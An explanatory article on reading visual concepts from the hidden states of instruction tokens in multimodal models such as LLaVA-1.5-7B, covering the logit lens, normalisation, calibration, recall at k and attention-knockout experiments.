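# Reading visual concepts from instruction tokens in multimodal language models by projecting them onto the vocabulary

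## What are instruction tokens, and why might they hold information about an image?

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. It converts an image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), puts them into one sequence with the user's written prompt, and generates an answer word by word. The pieces of the written prompt are the instruction tokens. If someone uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach and types "Describe the image", the instruction tokens are "Describe", "the" and "image", and at first they hold no information about the dog.

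Partway through the computation, information about the photograph may have moved into the vectors for the user's words. A researcher can take the model's vector for "describe", multiply it by the model's output matrix and get a ranked list of words. Some words on such lists name things in the picture that the prompt never mentions. These lists are weaker evidence that the information has moved than they appear to be, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how the model works.

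Researchers in this field usually study LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built from publicly available parts and data in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its 7-billion-parameter version dates from September 2023, which is old for this field, and its abilities are no longer a reason to choose it. But it is small, open and about as simple as such a model can be, and people still use it. Its Hugging Face model card, *llava 1.5 7b hf*, shows 2,867,462 downloads in a single month.

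### From a photograph to 576 image tokens

LLaVA-1.5-7B consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It cuts a 336 by 336 pixel image into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, which matches the image sequence length given in *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). CLIP passes the patches through 24 layers, and LLaVA-1.5 takes one vector per patch from the second-to-last layer, according to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation page. Patches exchange information inside CLIP, so the vector for the dog's ear already contains some information about the rest of the picture.

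These vectors have the wrong size for the language model. The connector corrects that with two matrix multiplications and a simple nonlinear function (GELU) between them:

$$v = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $z$ is CLIP's vector of 1,024 numbers for a patch, and $v$ is the resulting image token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The first LLaVA used a single matrix, and Liu and colleagues found that adding a second layer improved results.

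The connector gives image tokens the right size for the language model, but it doesn't turn them into words. If it did, the image token for the ear would land near the vector for the word "ear". Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, using a LLaVA-style model that they had trained around a different language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They compared each image token with every word vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The best matches reached only about 0.1, and most were junk, such as fragments of computer code. If a picture of a dog ever becomes something like the word "dog", that happens later, inside the language model.

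### The rest of the sequence

Text requires fewer processing steps than an image. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 entries. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, in a table. The embedding of "describe" is the same in every prompt, whatever the image.

The order of these pieces matters a great deal. A LLaVA-1.5 prompt usually opens with a system prompt, a fixed introduction that the user does not write. The version in SambaNova's *llava 7b* documentation begins "A chat between a curious human and an artificial intelligence assistant". A short label then opens the user's turn, followed by the 576 image tokens, the instruction, and a label that opens the assistant's turn. The last token of that closing label is the final position, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer.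 This position is part of the template rather than the user's text, which is important because many published readings come from there.

### What the 32 layers do

The language model is Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 2. It has 32 layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and outputs one vector per token. The vector for a token after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) numbers the embedding as layer 0 and the layer outputs as 1 to 32, so each token has 33 vectors in one pass. Identifying a particular hidden state of a token such as "describe" therefore requires naming the layer.

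Each layer performs two operations. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms every token's vector separately. The first is attention, and it is the only operation in the language model through which one token's vector can influence another's. From each hidden state, attention computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ to obtain a weight:

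$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $d$ is the dimension of the query vector. Token $i$ then receives the weighted sum of the other tokens' values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and the layer adds a transformed version of this sum to the token's hidden state. If the query of "describe" matches the keys of the patches that show the dog, the layer adds information from those patches to the hidden state of "describe", where it stays as later layers add to it. An instruction word could therefore hold information about the photograph.

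After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. This gives each entry a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write an answer, the model needs this step only at the last position in the prompt and at each token it generates afterwards. But the same calculation works on any vector of 4,096 numbers, including the hidden state of "describe" after layer 20. Applying it to earlier layers is called the logit lens.

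### The causal mask

The term $M_{ij}$ in the attention formula is the causal mask. It is 0 when token $j$ is at or before token $i$ in the sequence, and minus infinity when token $j$ comes later. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so a token receives no information from later tokens. Language models have this mask because they are trained to predict the next word, which would be pointless if that word were already visible.

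For a prompt in LLaVA-1.5's usual order, the mask settles who can receive what:

| Tokens | From the image | From the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | nothing | nothing |
| Image token | itself and earlier patches | nothing |
| Instruction token | all 576 image tokens | itself and earlier instruction tokens |
| Final position | all 576 image tokens | all instruction tokens |

So only instruction tokens that follow the image can hold information about it. If the user's question came before the image, the question's hidden states would be identical with or without the image, so any word for a beach found in them could not have come from the image.

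The mask also prevents the model's answer from affecting the instruction tokens. If the model answers "A dog is running on a beach", that answer can't be the reason "dog" appears at "describe". Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) point out in *What's in the Image?* that the hidden states of the image and the instruction stay fixed once the model starts to generate. The mask does allow instruction tokens to get information about the image indirectly, so the token "image" can get "dog" from "describe" rather than from the patches.

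Image tokens, by contrast, cannot receive information from a question that follows them, so they are the same whatever the user asks. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of question order in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared the hidden states of image patches in a full prompt with a baseline, the same patches when the model was given only the image. With the question after the image, the mean cosine similarity to the baseline was 0.91, and they attributed the small difference to the system prompt, which comes before the image. With the question first, the mean fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

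Question-first prompts mostly work worse, even though they let the model process the picture with the question already available. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.871 with the question last. With the question first, it answered "Yes" to everything and scored 0.500. This is a little surprising, because *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes training the original LLaVA with the image and question in random order in the first turn of each conversation. Whatever the reason, LLaVA-1.5 works with the image first, which is also the order that gives the instruction tokens access to the picture.

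Most current models share this layout, according to Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) in *Encoded but Unused*, so the same reasoning applies to them. Google's PaliGemma is an exception. It allows attention in both directions across the image and the whole prompt, as *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) notes, so an image token could pick up "dog" from the question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Understanding*, regard one-way attention as a defect. They changed the mask so that image tokens could attend to the question, and report an average gain of 6.2% over 12 benchmarks. However, one-way attention makes hidden states easier to interpret, because a word found in them has fewer possible sources.

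### What training asks of an instruction token

The mask shows that image information can reach "describe", but that doesn't explain why the information would be there, let alone in a form that the unembedding matrix turns into "dog".

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. In "Describe the image", the token after "Describe" is "the". If a model has learned from ordinary text, its final hidden state at "Describe" should give high scores to "the" and similar continuations. "Dog" would be a poor prediction there, even if the image shows a dog.

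The training that taught LLaVA about images demanded even less of these positions. It had two stages. In the first, only the connector learned, from 558,000 pairs of images and captions in the case of LLaVA-1.5, while CLIP and Vicuna stayed frozen. In the second, the connector and Vicuna learned together from 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The original LLaVA recipe computes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, from the assistant's answers alone:

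$$L = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{image},\ \text{instruction},\ x_{<i})$$

This formula conditions on the instruction's tokens but does not use them as targets, so the loss would not change if the model predicted nonsense at "describe".

But the formula also allows the model to store information about the dog at "describe", and training might indirectly encourage this. The answer tokens can attend to the instruction as well as to the image. If a summary of the image at "describe" made "dog" easier to predict in the answer, training would strengthen the weights that put the summary there. The summary would only have to be in a form that later tokens could use, and that form need not have anything to do with words.

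### Two explanations for the words

Researchers nonetheless find words for things in the image when they project instruction tokens onto the vocabulary. A visual word is one that names something in the image and does not occur in the prompt. There are broadly two possible explanations for why visual words appear.

One explanation is that the hidden state of "describe" has absorbed image content through attention, in a form close enough to the model's representation of words for the unembedding matrix to pick it out. Kaduri and colleagues cut attention between groups of tokens and argue from the results that instruction tokens store a general description of the image. It is also plausible that this content takes a word-like form. Kim and colleagues found that image tokens, whose nearest words at the input were junk, often gave fitting words at the output, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts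 of a cat, although the model was not trained to produce them. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) projected the output of the five attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention) that contributed most to moving information from image to text. Most of them yielded words relevant in meaning, though some influential heads yielded nothing readable. The words in both of these studies come from projecting onto the vocabulary, however, so they aren't independent evidence that the projection is reliable.

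On the other account, the word is an artefact of the projection. The unembedding matrix ranks all 32,000 entries for any vector, even random noise, so there is always a top ten. Training fitted the matrix to hidden states from the last layer, so its output for layer 15 is not guaranteed to be meaningful. Words such as "dog", "man" and "street" are also common in descriptions of photographs, so the model may rank them highly whether or not a particular photograph contains them. A person who reads the list while looking at the picture will tend to notice the matches. Even a sensible word need not come from the image. Fan and colleagues projected the final position of a question beginning "How many cars" and found "number" at layer 10. That word is not in the prompt, but it reflects the kind of question, and they conclude that at such depths the model is identifying the task and not yet using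 the picture.

Both accounts could be true at once, for different words or even for different layers at the same token. Changing the image should help distinguish them. Suppose the instruction is still "Describe the image", but the dog in the photograph is replaced with a cat. If the word "dog" was grounded, meaning that it came from the photograph, it should now rank lower in the list, whereas it should keep roughly the same rank if it came from the projection or from language patterns the model has learned.

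## How is an instruction token turned into a list of words?

The procedure takes one run of the model and one extra matrix multiplication. For the photograph of the dog on the beach, the steps are:

1. Choose an image and a prompt, and put the image first so that the instruction tokens can attend to it.
2. Run the whole input through the model once (a forward pass). The model doesn't need to write an answer.
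3. Store the hidden state of every instruction token after every layer.
4. Take one of these hidden states, say "describe" after layer 20, and apply the model's final normalisation to it.
5. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each vocabulary entry.
6. Convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax, sort them, and list the top k entries, often five or ten.

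As a formula:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_i^{\ell})\right)$$

The hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is $h_i^{\ell}$, and the unembedding matrix is $W_U$. The score of a word $w$ is $s_w = u_w \cdot \operatorname{norm}(h_i^{\ell})$, where $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for that word.

Projecting the tokens takes little time. Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Lens Score*, project every instruction token to detect objects that a model has made up. In LLaVA, the projection took 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 1,870 for generating the answer. The three tokens of "Describe the image" have 33 hidden states each, so projecting them all gives 99 lists for one photograph, or 990 words at ten per list. Anyone who searches all of these words for something in the picture will probably find it, so it is best to fix the settings before looking at the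 lists.

### What the normalisation does

Vicuna, like other Llama models, uses root-mean-square normalisation. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\operatorname{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

where $d$ is 4,096, $g$ is a learned list of 4,096 gains, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Leaving out the division keeps the words in the same order, because it scales every score by the same positive number, but it changes the probabilities. Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, and a longer vector gives bigger gaps between scores, so the softmax gives the top word a higher probability just because the vector is longer. Scores also can't be compared across layers or tokens.

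Leaving out the gains is worse because it can change which word comes first, as the gains enlarge some coordinates and shrink others. The gains are the same for every input, so one can multiply them into the unembedding matrix beforehand. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this step as folding.

Several papers, including those by Fan and colleagues and Lai and colleagues, print the formula without normalisation. Their code may still apply it, so someone who implements the formula as printed could get a different list of words from the same hidden state.

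### Why the last layer's matrix can work on earlier layers

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020, after experiments with the text-only model GPT-2. The method is unusual because it applies the unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, while in normal use the matrix receives only those from the last layer.

What makes it plausible is that each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update as

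$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $f$ the output of the feed-forward network. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The final hidden state is therefore the state after layer 15 plus everything that layers 16 to 32 add:

$$h_i^{32} = h_i^{15} + \sum_{m=16}^{32}\left(a_i^{m} + f_i^{m}\right)$$

Suppose attention in layer 15 adds a vector that points in the same direction as the row for "dog". That vector stays in the sum until the end and raises the score of "dog" unless a later layer cancels it. The logit lens gives the score the word would get if the remaining layers added nothing.

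The later layers do add things, and they may also convert information from one form to another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that the logit lens assumes the same coordinates in all layers, and its Jacobian lens is meant to correct for this. The assumption fails badly in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens did not produce plausible predictions for the text models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

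Neo and colleagues were surprised that the logit lens worked on LLaVA's image tokens, because the model never learned to predict a next word at those positions. It is less surprising that the lens works on instruction tokens, since Vicuna was trained on plenty of text, but that training also fills the lists with likely next words. In an example from *LatentLens* (2026), a method that compares hidden states with stored text returned "couch" for an image token, while the logit lens returned "potato", presumably as in "couch potato".

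### A worked example

Suppose a model has hidden states of three numbers, a vocabulary of four words and, for simplicity, no normalisation. The hidden state of "describe" is (2, 1, 0) when the model gets the dog photograph and (2, 0, 0) when it gets no image. The score for "dog" with the photograph comes from multiplying each entry of (2, 1, 0) by the matching entry of the vector for "dog", (1, 1, 0), and adding the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3.

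| Word | Word vector | Score with image | Probability with image | Score without image | Probability without image | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.66 | 4 | 0.78 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| is | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| red | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The word "the" comes first with or without the photograph, which makes sense for a token that "the" usually follows. A top-1 list would give no hint that the image had any effect. The last column is the image contrast:

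$$\Delta_w = s_w(\text{with image}) - s_w(\text{without image})$$

It is 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, so it picks out the one word whose score the photograph changed.

The contrast uses scores rather than probabilities because probabilities have to add up to 1. The probability of "the" drops from 0.78 to 0.66 even though its score stays at 4, because the probability of "dog" rises. Normalisation causes a milder version of this problem. With the division included and all gains set to 1, the contrasts become about 0.59 for "dog", −0.37 for "the", −0.18 for "is" and 0 for "red". "Dog" still stands out, but small non-zero contrasts for other words are normal in a real model and don't need separate explanations.

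"Without image" can mean deleting the image tokens or replacing the image with a blank one or a different photograph. Deleting the tokens moves the instruction 576 places towards the start of the sequence, which might itself change a score. Replacing the image avoids this shift. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) used blank images with Qwen3-VL-8B and read the position just before the answer with a version of the Jacobian lens. For a question about a skateboarding move, the correct word, "grind", ranked 1st with the photograph and 9th with a blank image, so a top-ten list would have included it either way.

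A positive contrast shows that the image raised the word's score, not that the object is in the picture. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 500 photographs and examined 190 points where it named an object that wasn't there. At each point, they recorded the highest score among absent objects. This score averaged 35.23 without the image and 36.44 with it, so the image, if anything, slightly raised the scores of wrong words. These scores were for the model's next output word, not for instruction tokens, but the same caution applies.

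### Which tokens to project

The list at each position is biased toward words that usually come next. A noun probably follows "the", so "dog" in the list for "the" may partly be a prediction of how the sentence continues. That explanation is less plausible for "dog" in the list for "describe".

A full stop at the end of the instruction can attend to the image and the whole instruction, so it could hold a good deal of information despite having little meaning of its own. The chat template's tokens come next. They are the same in every conversation, and reading them doesn't directly show what the tokens of the user's words hold. The words read from the last template token, at the final position, may relate to the coming answer or the type of question, like the "number" that Fan and colleagues found there. A visual word at the final position is therefore weak evidence that "describe" holds anything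 visual.

Lai and colleagues calculate the probability of a given object word at every instruction token and keep the highest, so they don't have to choose a position. Averaging over several of the best tokens worked slightly worse. However, taking the maximum means that a longer prompt gives every word more chances to get a high value, including words for absent objects. This makes values from prompts of different lengths hard to compare.

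### Which layers to project

The best layer depends on the model and on what one wants to find. Neo and colleagues used 170 photographs to measure how often the top word for an image token covering an object was the object's name. In the best layer for each photograph, this was true of 23.7% of these tokens on average, and that layer was on average 25.7 out of 33. The percentage overstates how well the method would work in practice, because nobody knows in advance which layer will be best for a given photograph.

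*Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) also found a late peak at image tokens. The share of caption words among the projected words rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then began to fall around layer 33. The paper suggests this is because the last layers prepare the output and deal less with the content of the image.

For instruction tokens, Lai and colleagues use the second-to-last layer (31 in LLaVA and 35 in Qwen3-VL). They judged layers by how well the scores separated real objects from made-up ones. Deeper layers did better in LLaVA, but in Qwen3-VL the results varied noticeably from one layer to the next. They attribute this variation to Qwen3-VL's DeepStack design, which feeds features from the image encoder into the language model at intermediate layers. A setting that works for LLaVA-1.5 may therefore not work for a newer model.

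Some researchers take a word's highest probability over all layers. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) mentions earlier work that did this, but uses only the last layer, after training the model to make its image tokens readable there. Taking the maximum is convenient, but it gives each word about 33 chances to look important. It is safer to choose a layer on one set of images and report results on another.

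### Lists, ranks and probabilities

A top-k list is good for exploring because it can contain words nobody thought to look for, but it omits everything below the cut-off. If the question is about a particular word, that word's rank is more informative. Veikherman and colleagues define the rank as 1 plus the number of vocabulary entries with a higher score, so "dog" has rank 2 in the worked example.

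The LessWrong post *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens* (2026) gives ranks out of 32,000 for image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the plain logit lens, objects in the picture ranked about 11th, while absent objects ranked 282nd or worse. These ranks clearly separate the two groups, but a typical object in the picture would have just missed a top-ten list.

Probabilities contain information that ranks lose, such as how far the top word is ahead of the second. But each word's probability depends on the scores of all the other words in the vocabulary, and the softmax exaggerates large gaps between scores. Lai and colleagues divide all scores by a temperature of 10 before the softmax to reduce this exaggeration. In the worked example, that would change the probability of "the" from 0.66 to 0.29 and that of "dog" from 0.24 to 0.27, leaving the order the same.

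### Words that are not single tokens

Each row of the unembedding matrix corresponds to a token, and many words consist of several tokens, so a result may be only part of a word. For a photograph of a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues got "swe" and "diam", which they completed as "sweater" and "diamond" by what they call an educated guess. The guesses are reasonable, but they rely on the photograph to interpret tokens that are meant to be evidence about it.

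Huang and Wang note that Qwen3-VL's tokenizer has a single token for "bicycle" with a space in front, but splits the word without the space into "b" and "icycle". A high score for "b" would be little evidence that the instruction token represents a bicycle.

There are several ways to deal with split names:

- Lai and colleagues score only the first token of the name. This is simple, but different words can share a first token.
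- Esmaeilkhani and Latecki treat the name as a set of tokens. Their training objective handles each one separately and averages the results.
- Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use first tokens as clues. The model proposes whole phrases that fit the clues, and they compare each phrase's representation with the original hidden state. They tested this on text-only models.
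- Cho and Kim leave split names out. They started from 403 names for 80 kinds of object, and only 176 of the names were single tokens. These covered 62 of the 80 kinds.

Synonyms cause the opposite problem, spreading one concept over many tokens. When Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and asked which country it represented, five of the top ten entries were forms of "Canada" or "Canadian", and a sixth was the Chinese word for Canada. Lai and colleagues list synonyms as a limitation of their method, which gives too low a score when the answer and the instruction token's list use different words for the same thing.

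The usual remedy is to accept any word from a list of synonyms. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), for example, uses an existing synonym map for common objects. But an object with ten accepted names has more chances of a match than an object with one, so a fair comparison would give absent objects equally long lists.

### Recall at k

To go beyond hand-picked examples, researchers compare the lists with annotations, which are records by people of what each photograph contains. The most common measure is recall at k. Cho and Kim use a version that counts a list as a success if it contains at least one correct word:

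$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\operatorname{Top}_k(p_n) \cap G_n \neq \varnothing\}$$

$N$ is the number of lists, $G_n$ is the set of accepted names for objects in the photograph for list $n$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two sets overlap and 0 if they don't. In the worked example, recall is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. Other papers use "recall" for a stricter measure, the share of all correct words that appear in the list, so the numbers aren't interchangeable.

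Cho and Kim applied their version to 173,173 image tokens from the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They did this twice, first ranking the full vocabulary of 151,665 entries and then only the 176 object names.

| Words ranked | Recall at 1 | Recall at 10 | Recall at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 2.03% | 12.38% | 21.72% |
| 176 object names | 40.44% | 79.78% | 89.24% |

Restricting the vocabulary makes the lists far easier to read by removing "the", punctuation and word fragments, but it also guarantees that every list consists of objects, even one made from random noise. If a photograph has six accepted names, one random pick from the 176 would be correct about 3% of the time, so 40.44% is well above chance. However, 30 random picks would include at least one correct name about 68% of the time, so 89.24% is much less impressive than it looks. A model that always favoured common objects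 would beat both chance levels without using the image. A better baseline is to score the same lists against the annotations of a different photograph.

At the extreme, the vocabulary has only two words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares "dog" with "grass" at each image token and assigns the patch to whichever scores higher. This works well for mapping where the dog is, but it labels every patch "dog" or "grass", even a patch of sky.

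Annotations have gaps too. The 80 kinds of object in Cho and Kim's test don't include beaches or sand, so a list with "beach" and "sand" for the dog photograph would count as a failure.

### Calibration

Some words score highly whatever the image is. One can correct for this by subtracting each word's mean score over many images:

$$\tilde{s}_w = s_w(h) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_w(h_n)$$

If "the" scores 4 for the dog photograph and 4 on average, its calibrated score is 0. If "dog" scores 3 and averages 2.2, its calibrated score is 0.8, and it moves to the top. The LessWrong post used this correction to read words from LLaVA's image encoder, and found that without it, words that score highly on every image hid the informative ones.

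Huang and Wang do something similar one step earlier. They average the hidden states from a set of ordinary photographs and subtract that mean, $\mu$, before projecting. Without normalisation the two methods are identical, because the projection is linear:

$$u_w \cdot (h - \mu) = u_w \cdot h - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_w \cdot h_n$$

With normalisation they differ somewhat. Before the subtraction, the averaged image tokens of a bicycle photograph gave entries such as "photo", "image" and a pair of asterisks, which came up for almost every picture. Afterwards "bicycle" ranked much higher. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), removing a shared component from image tokens in layers 26 to 28 similarly replaced words like "a" and "in" with "bench" and "refrigerator".

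These corrections were developed for image tokens and the image encoder. Huang and Wang found that the position before the answer was readable without correction. Instruction tokens probably need calibration more than that position does, because the next word of the prompt may rank above the visual concepts. The mean should come from the same prompt, token and layer, because "describe" and "image" are biased towards different words.

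Calibration also depends on the choice of reference images. If most of them contain people, "person" has a high mean, so its calibrated score will be low even for a photograph with a person in the middle. If they all show dogs, "dog" could disappear from the top of the list for the photograph of the dog on the beach.

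## How does image information reach the instruction tokens, and in which layers?

Attention knockout is a way to test whether image information reaches the instruction tokens that doesn't require projecting anything onto the vocabulary. A researcher blocks attention between two groups of tokens, runs the model and checks how the answer changes. If the answer gets worse when an instruction token such as "describe" can't attend to the image, information the answer needed was probably passing from the image to that token.

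The block is a second mask, added to the causal mask in the attention formula:

$$M^{\text{KO}}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S$ is the group of tokens that would send information, such as the image tokens, and $T$ is the group that would receive it. The researcher can apply the block in all layers or only some, which helps show in which layers information moves.

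When knockout blocks a token from attending to the image, the token's remaining attention weights still add up to 1, so its attention shifts to other tokens. If "describe" gave 60% of its attention to the image and 40% to other text, blocking the image multiplies the weights on the other text by 2.5. This changes the hidden state of "describe" even if the image tokens carried no useful information.

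### Describing a photograph through the prompt's text

Kaduri and colleagues ran their main knockouts on InternVL2-76B, which is about ten times the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 80 photographs from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, with the instruction "describe the image". They had noticed that the prompt's text made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the generated tokens, which is odd for such a generic instruction.

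They first blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image in every layer. The prompt's text could still attend to it, so image information could reach the generated tokens only through that text. The model still produced recognisable descriptions. For a photograph of a black cat in a white bathroom sink, it described the cat, the sink and their colours correctly but left out the faucet and the toothpaste. For one of a marine with a smartphone and a bottle, it mentioned the person and the sunglasses, left out the phone and the bottle, and described a white cap as black. The prompt "describe the image" doesn't mention a cat or a sink, so the text tokens held information about that particular photograph.

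To put a number on this, Kaduri and colleagues had GPT-4 list the physical objects in the model's normal description and in the one produced under knockout, and then match the lists. Precision $P$ is the share of objects in the new description that were also in the normal one. Recall $R$ is the share of the original objects that survived. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In one case the normal description mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, and the new one mentioned only the pigeon. Precision was 1 and recall was 1/3, so F1 was 0.5.

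The average score over the 80 photographs was 0.4, about half the practical maximum. Even descriptions that the knockout barely affected scored only about 0.8, because GPT-4 doesn't always extract the same objects from a text. In one example, it found six objects in the normal description on one occasion and seven on another. GPT-4 agreed with human raters 95.7% of the time on whether a description mentioned a given object. But the score treats the model's own normal description as correct, so an object that both descriptions wrongly mention counts as a success.

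Kaduri and colleagues then did the reverse, blocking the prompt's text from attending to the image but letting the generated tokens attend to it. F1 fell to 0. The model generated apologies for having no access to visual content, and in some cases kept repeating "I'm sorry". They conclude that the text tokens hold a compressed description of the image that the model needs for its answer. The earlier score of 0.4 supports the claim that the text tokens hold such a description well. The score of 0 is harder to interpret, but the evidence about layers helps.

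In both results, the blocked group appears to include every token between the image and the answer. In a later experiment, Kaduri and colleagues count 60 query tokens, far more than "describe the image" needs, so the count must include parts of the chat template. The knockouts therefore don't show how much of the description is at "describe" and how much is at template tokens such as the final position.

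### What survives and what gets lost

Kaduri and colleagues also asked the model questions about photographs after taking the image away. They ran the model on an image with the prompt "describe the image", kept only the stored internal vectors for the text tokens, and then asked a new question. These vectors were computed before the new question was asked, so the image information in them could not depend on it.

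The questions came from MME, a benchmark that asks two questions about each image, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. Random guessing would get 50% of the questions right, and both questions right for 25% of the images. With only the text tokens, the model scored 61.0% and 28.5% on these two measures. The full model scored 84.8% and 70.6%.

| Task | Accuracy, text tokens only | Accuracy, full model | Both right, text tokens only | Both right, full model |
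|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 73.5% | 83.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Artwork | 72.5% | 86.9% | 49.5% | 75.4% |
| Poster | 71.1% | 90.1% | 48.3% | 84.4% |
| Celebrity | 70.0% | 83.2% | 41.8% | 66.5% |
| Landmark | 64.9% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 80.7% |
| Existence of an object | 56.7% | 98.3% | 13.3% | 96.8% |
| Reading text | 55.0% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| Position | 53.3% | 80.0% | 16.7% | 60.0% |
| Count | 46.7% | 81.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
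| Colour | 46.7% | 86.7% | 3.3% | 76.7% |

The text tokens contain a fair amount of information about the image as a whole, such as whether it shows a beach scene or a film poster. For scenes, they preserve about 70% of the full model's advantage over guessing. On counts, colours, positions and written text, the model is at or near chance. For colour, it got almost half of the single questions right but almost none of the pairs, as happens when a model gives the same answer to both questions in a pair. The bottom five tasks are small (30 images each, except 20 for reading text), so 56.7% on existence is only four more correct answers than expected from guessing.

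The existence result is surprising, because if "describe" held something like the word "dog", the model should be able to answer whether there is a dog in the picture. But the failure doesn't prove that the information was missing. When Kaduri and colleagues added the 2% of image tokens that had received the most attention, accuracy on existence rose to 85.0%, although those image tokens gave only 65.0% without the text tokens. Some of the failure may therefore come from running the model without any image tokens, which is an unusual input for it.

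The text tokens also hold some information that the model's written description omits. When GPT-4 answered the questions from the description alone, it scored 35.9% on celebrities, compared with 70.0% from the text tokens. This comparison puts the description at a slight disadvantage, because a score well below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests that GPT-4 often declined to answer.

The details seem to reach the answer directly from the image. Kaduri and colleagues examined 231 objects that disappeared from the descriptions under knockout, checking where the model attended when it named them without the knockout. In the middle layers, attention peaked on the object or within one image token of it in almost 73% of cases. So when the model writes "toothpaste", it probably gets the information from the patches that show the tube, and the instruction token "describe" may never have contained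 that information.

### The same tests on LLaVA-1.5

Kaduri and colleagues report the same pattern for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the text tokens are essential and most of the transfer happens in layers 4 to 20. That range covers about half of the model, compared with a quarter in InternVL2-76B, and they attribute the difference to LLaVA's smaller size. They also report 256 image tokens for LLaVA-1.5 instead of the usual 576, which is either an error or a sign of a non-standard setup.

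Fan and colleagues did a similar experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B with standard benchmarks. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. They deleted the image's entries from this cache in all layers, which hides the image from the generated tokens but leaves the entries for the prompt's text unchanged. On MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, the overall score fell from 31.2 to 26.1. The recognition score fell only from 36.1 to 33.1, while the score for reading text fell from 23.9 to 13.5.

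This again suggests that the text tokens hold the general content of an image and much less of its detail. The score barely changed (62.0 to 61.7) on GQA, which asks questions about everyday photographs that can be answered in a word or short phrase. Such short answers depend mostly on the final position, which had already attended to the image before the deletion took effect.

### Two stages, or one?

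The layer at which image information reaches the instruction tokens affects how projections of their hidden states should be interpreted. If no image information arrives before layer 9, for example, there is reason to doubt that a visual word decoded from the token "describe" at layer 3 reflects the image. Researchers disagree about whether image information reaches the instruction tokens in the early layers.

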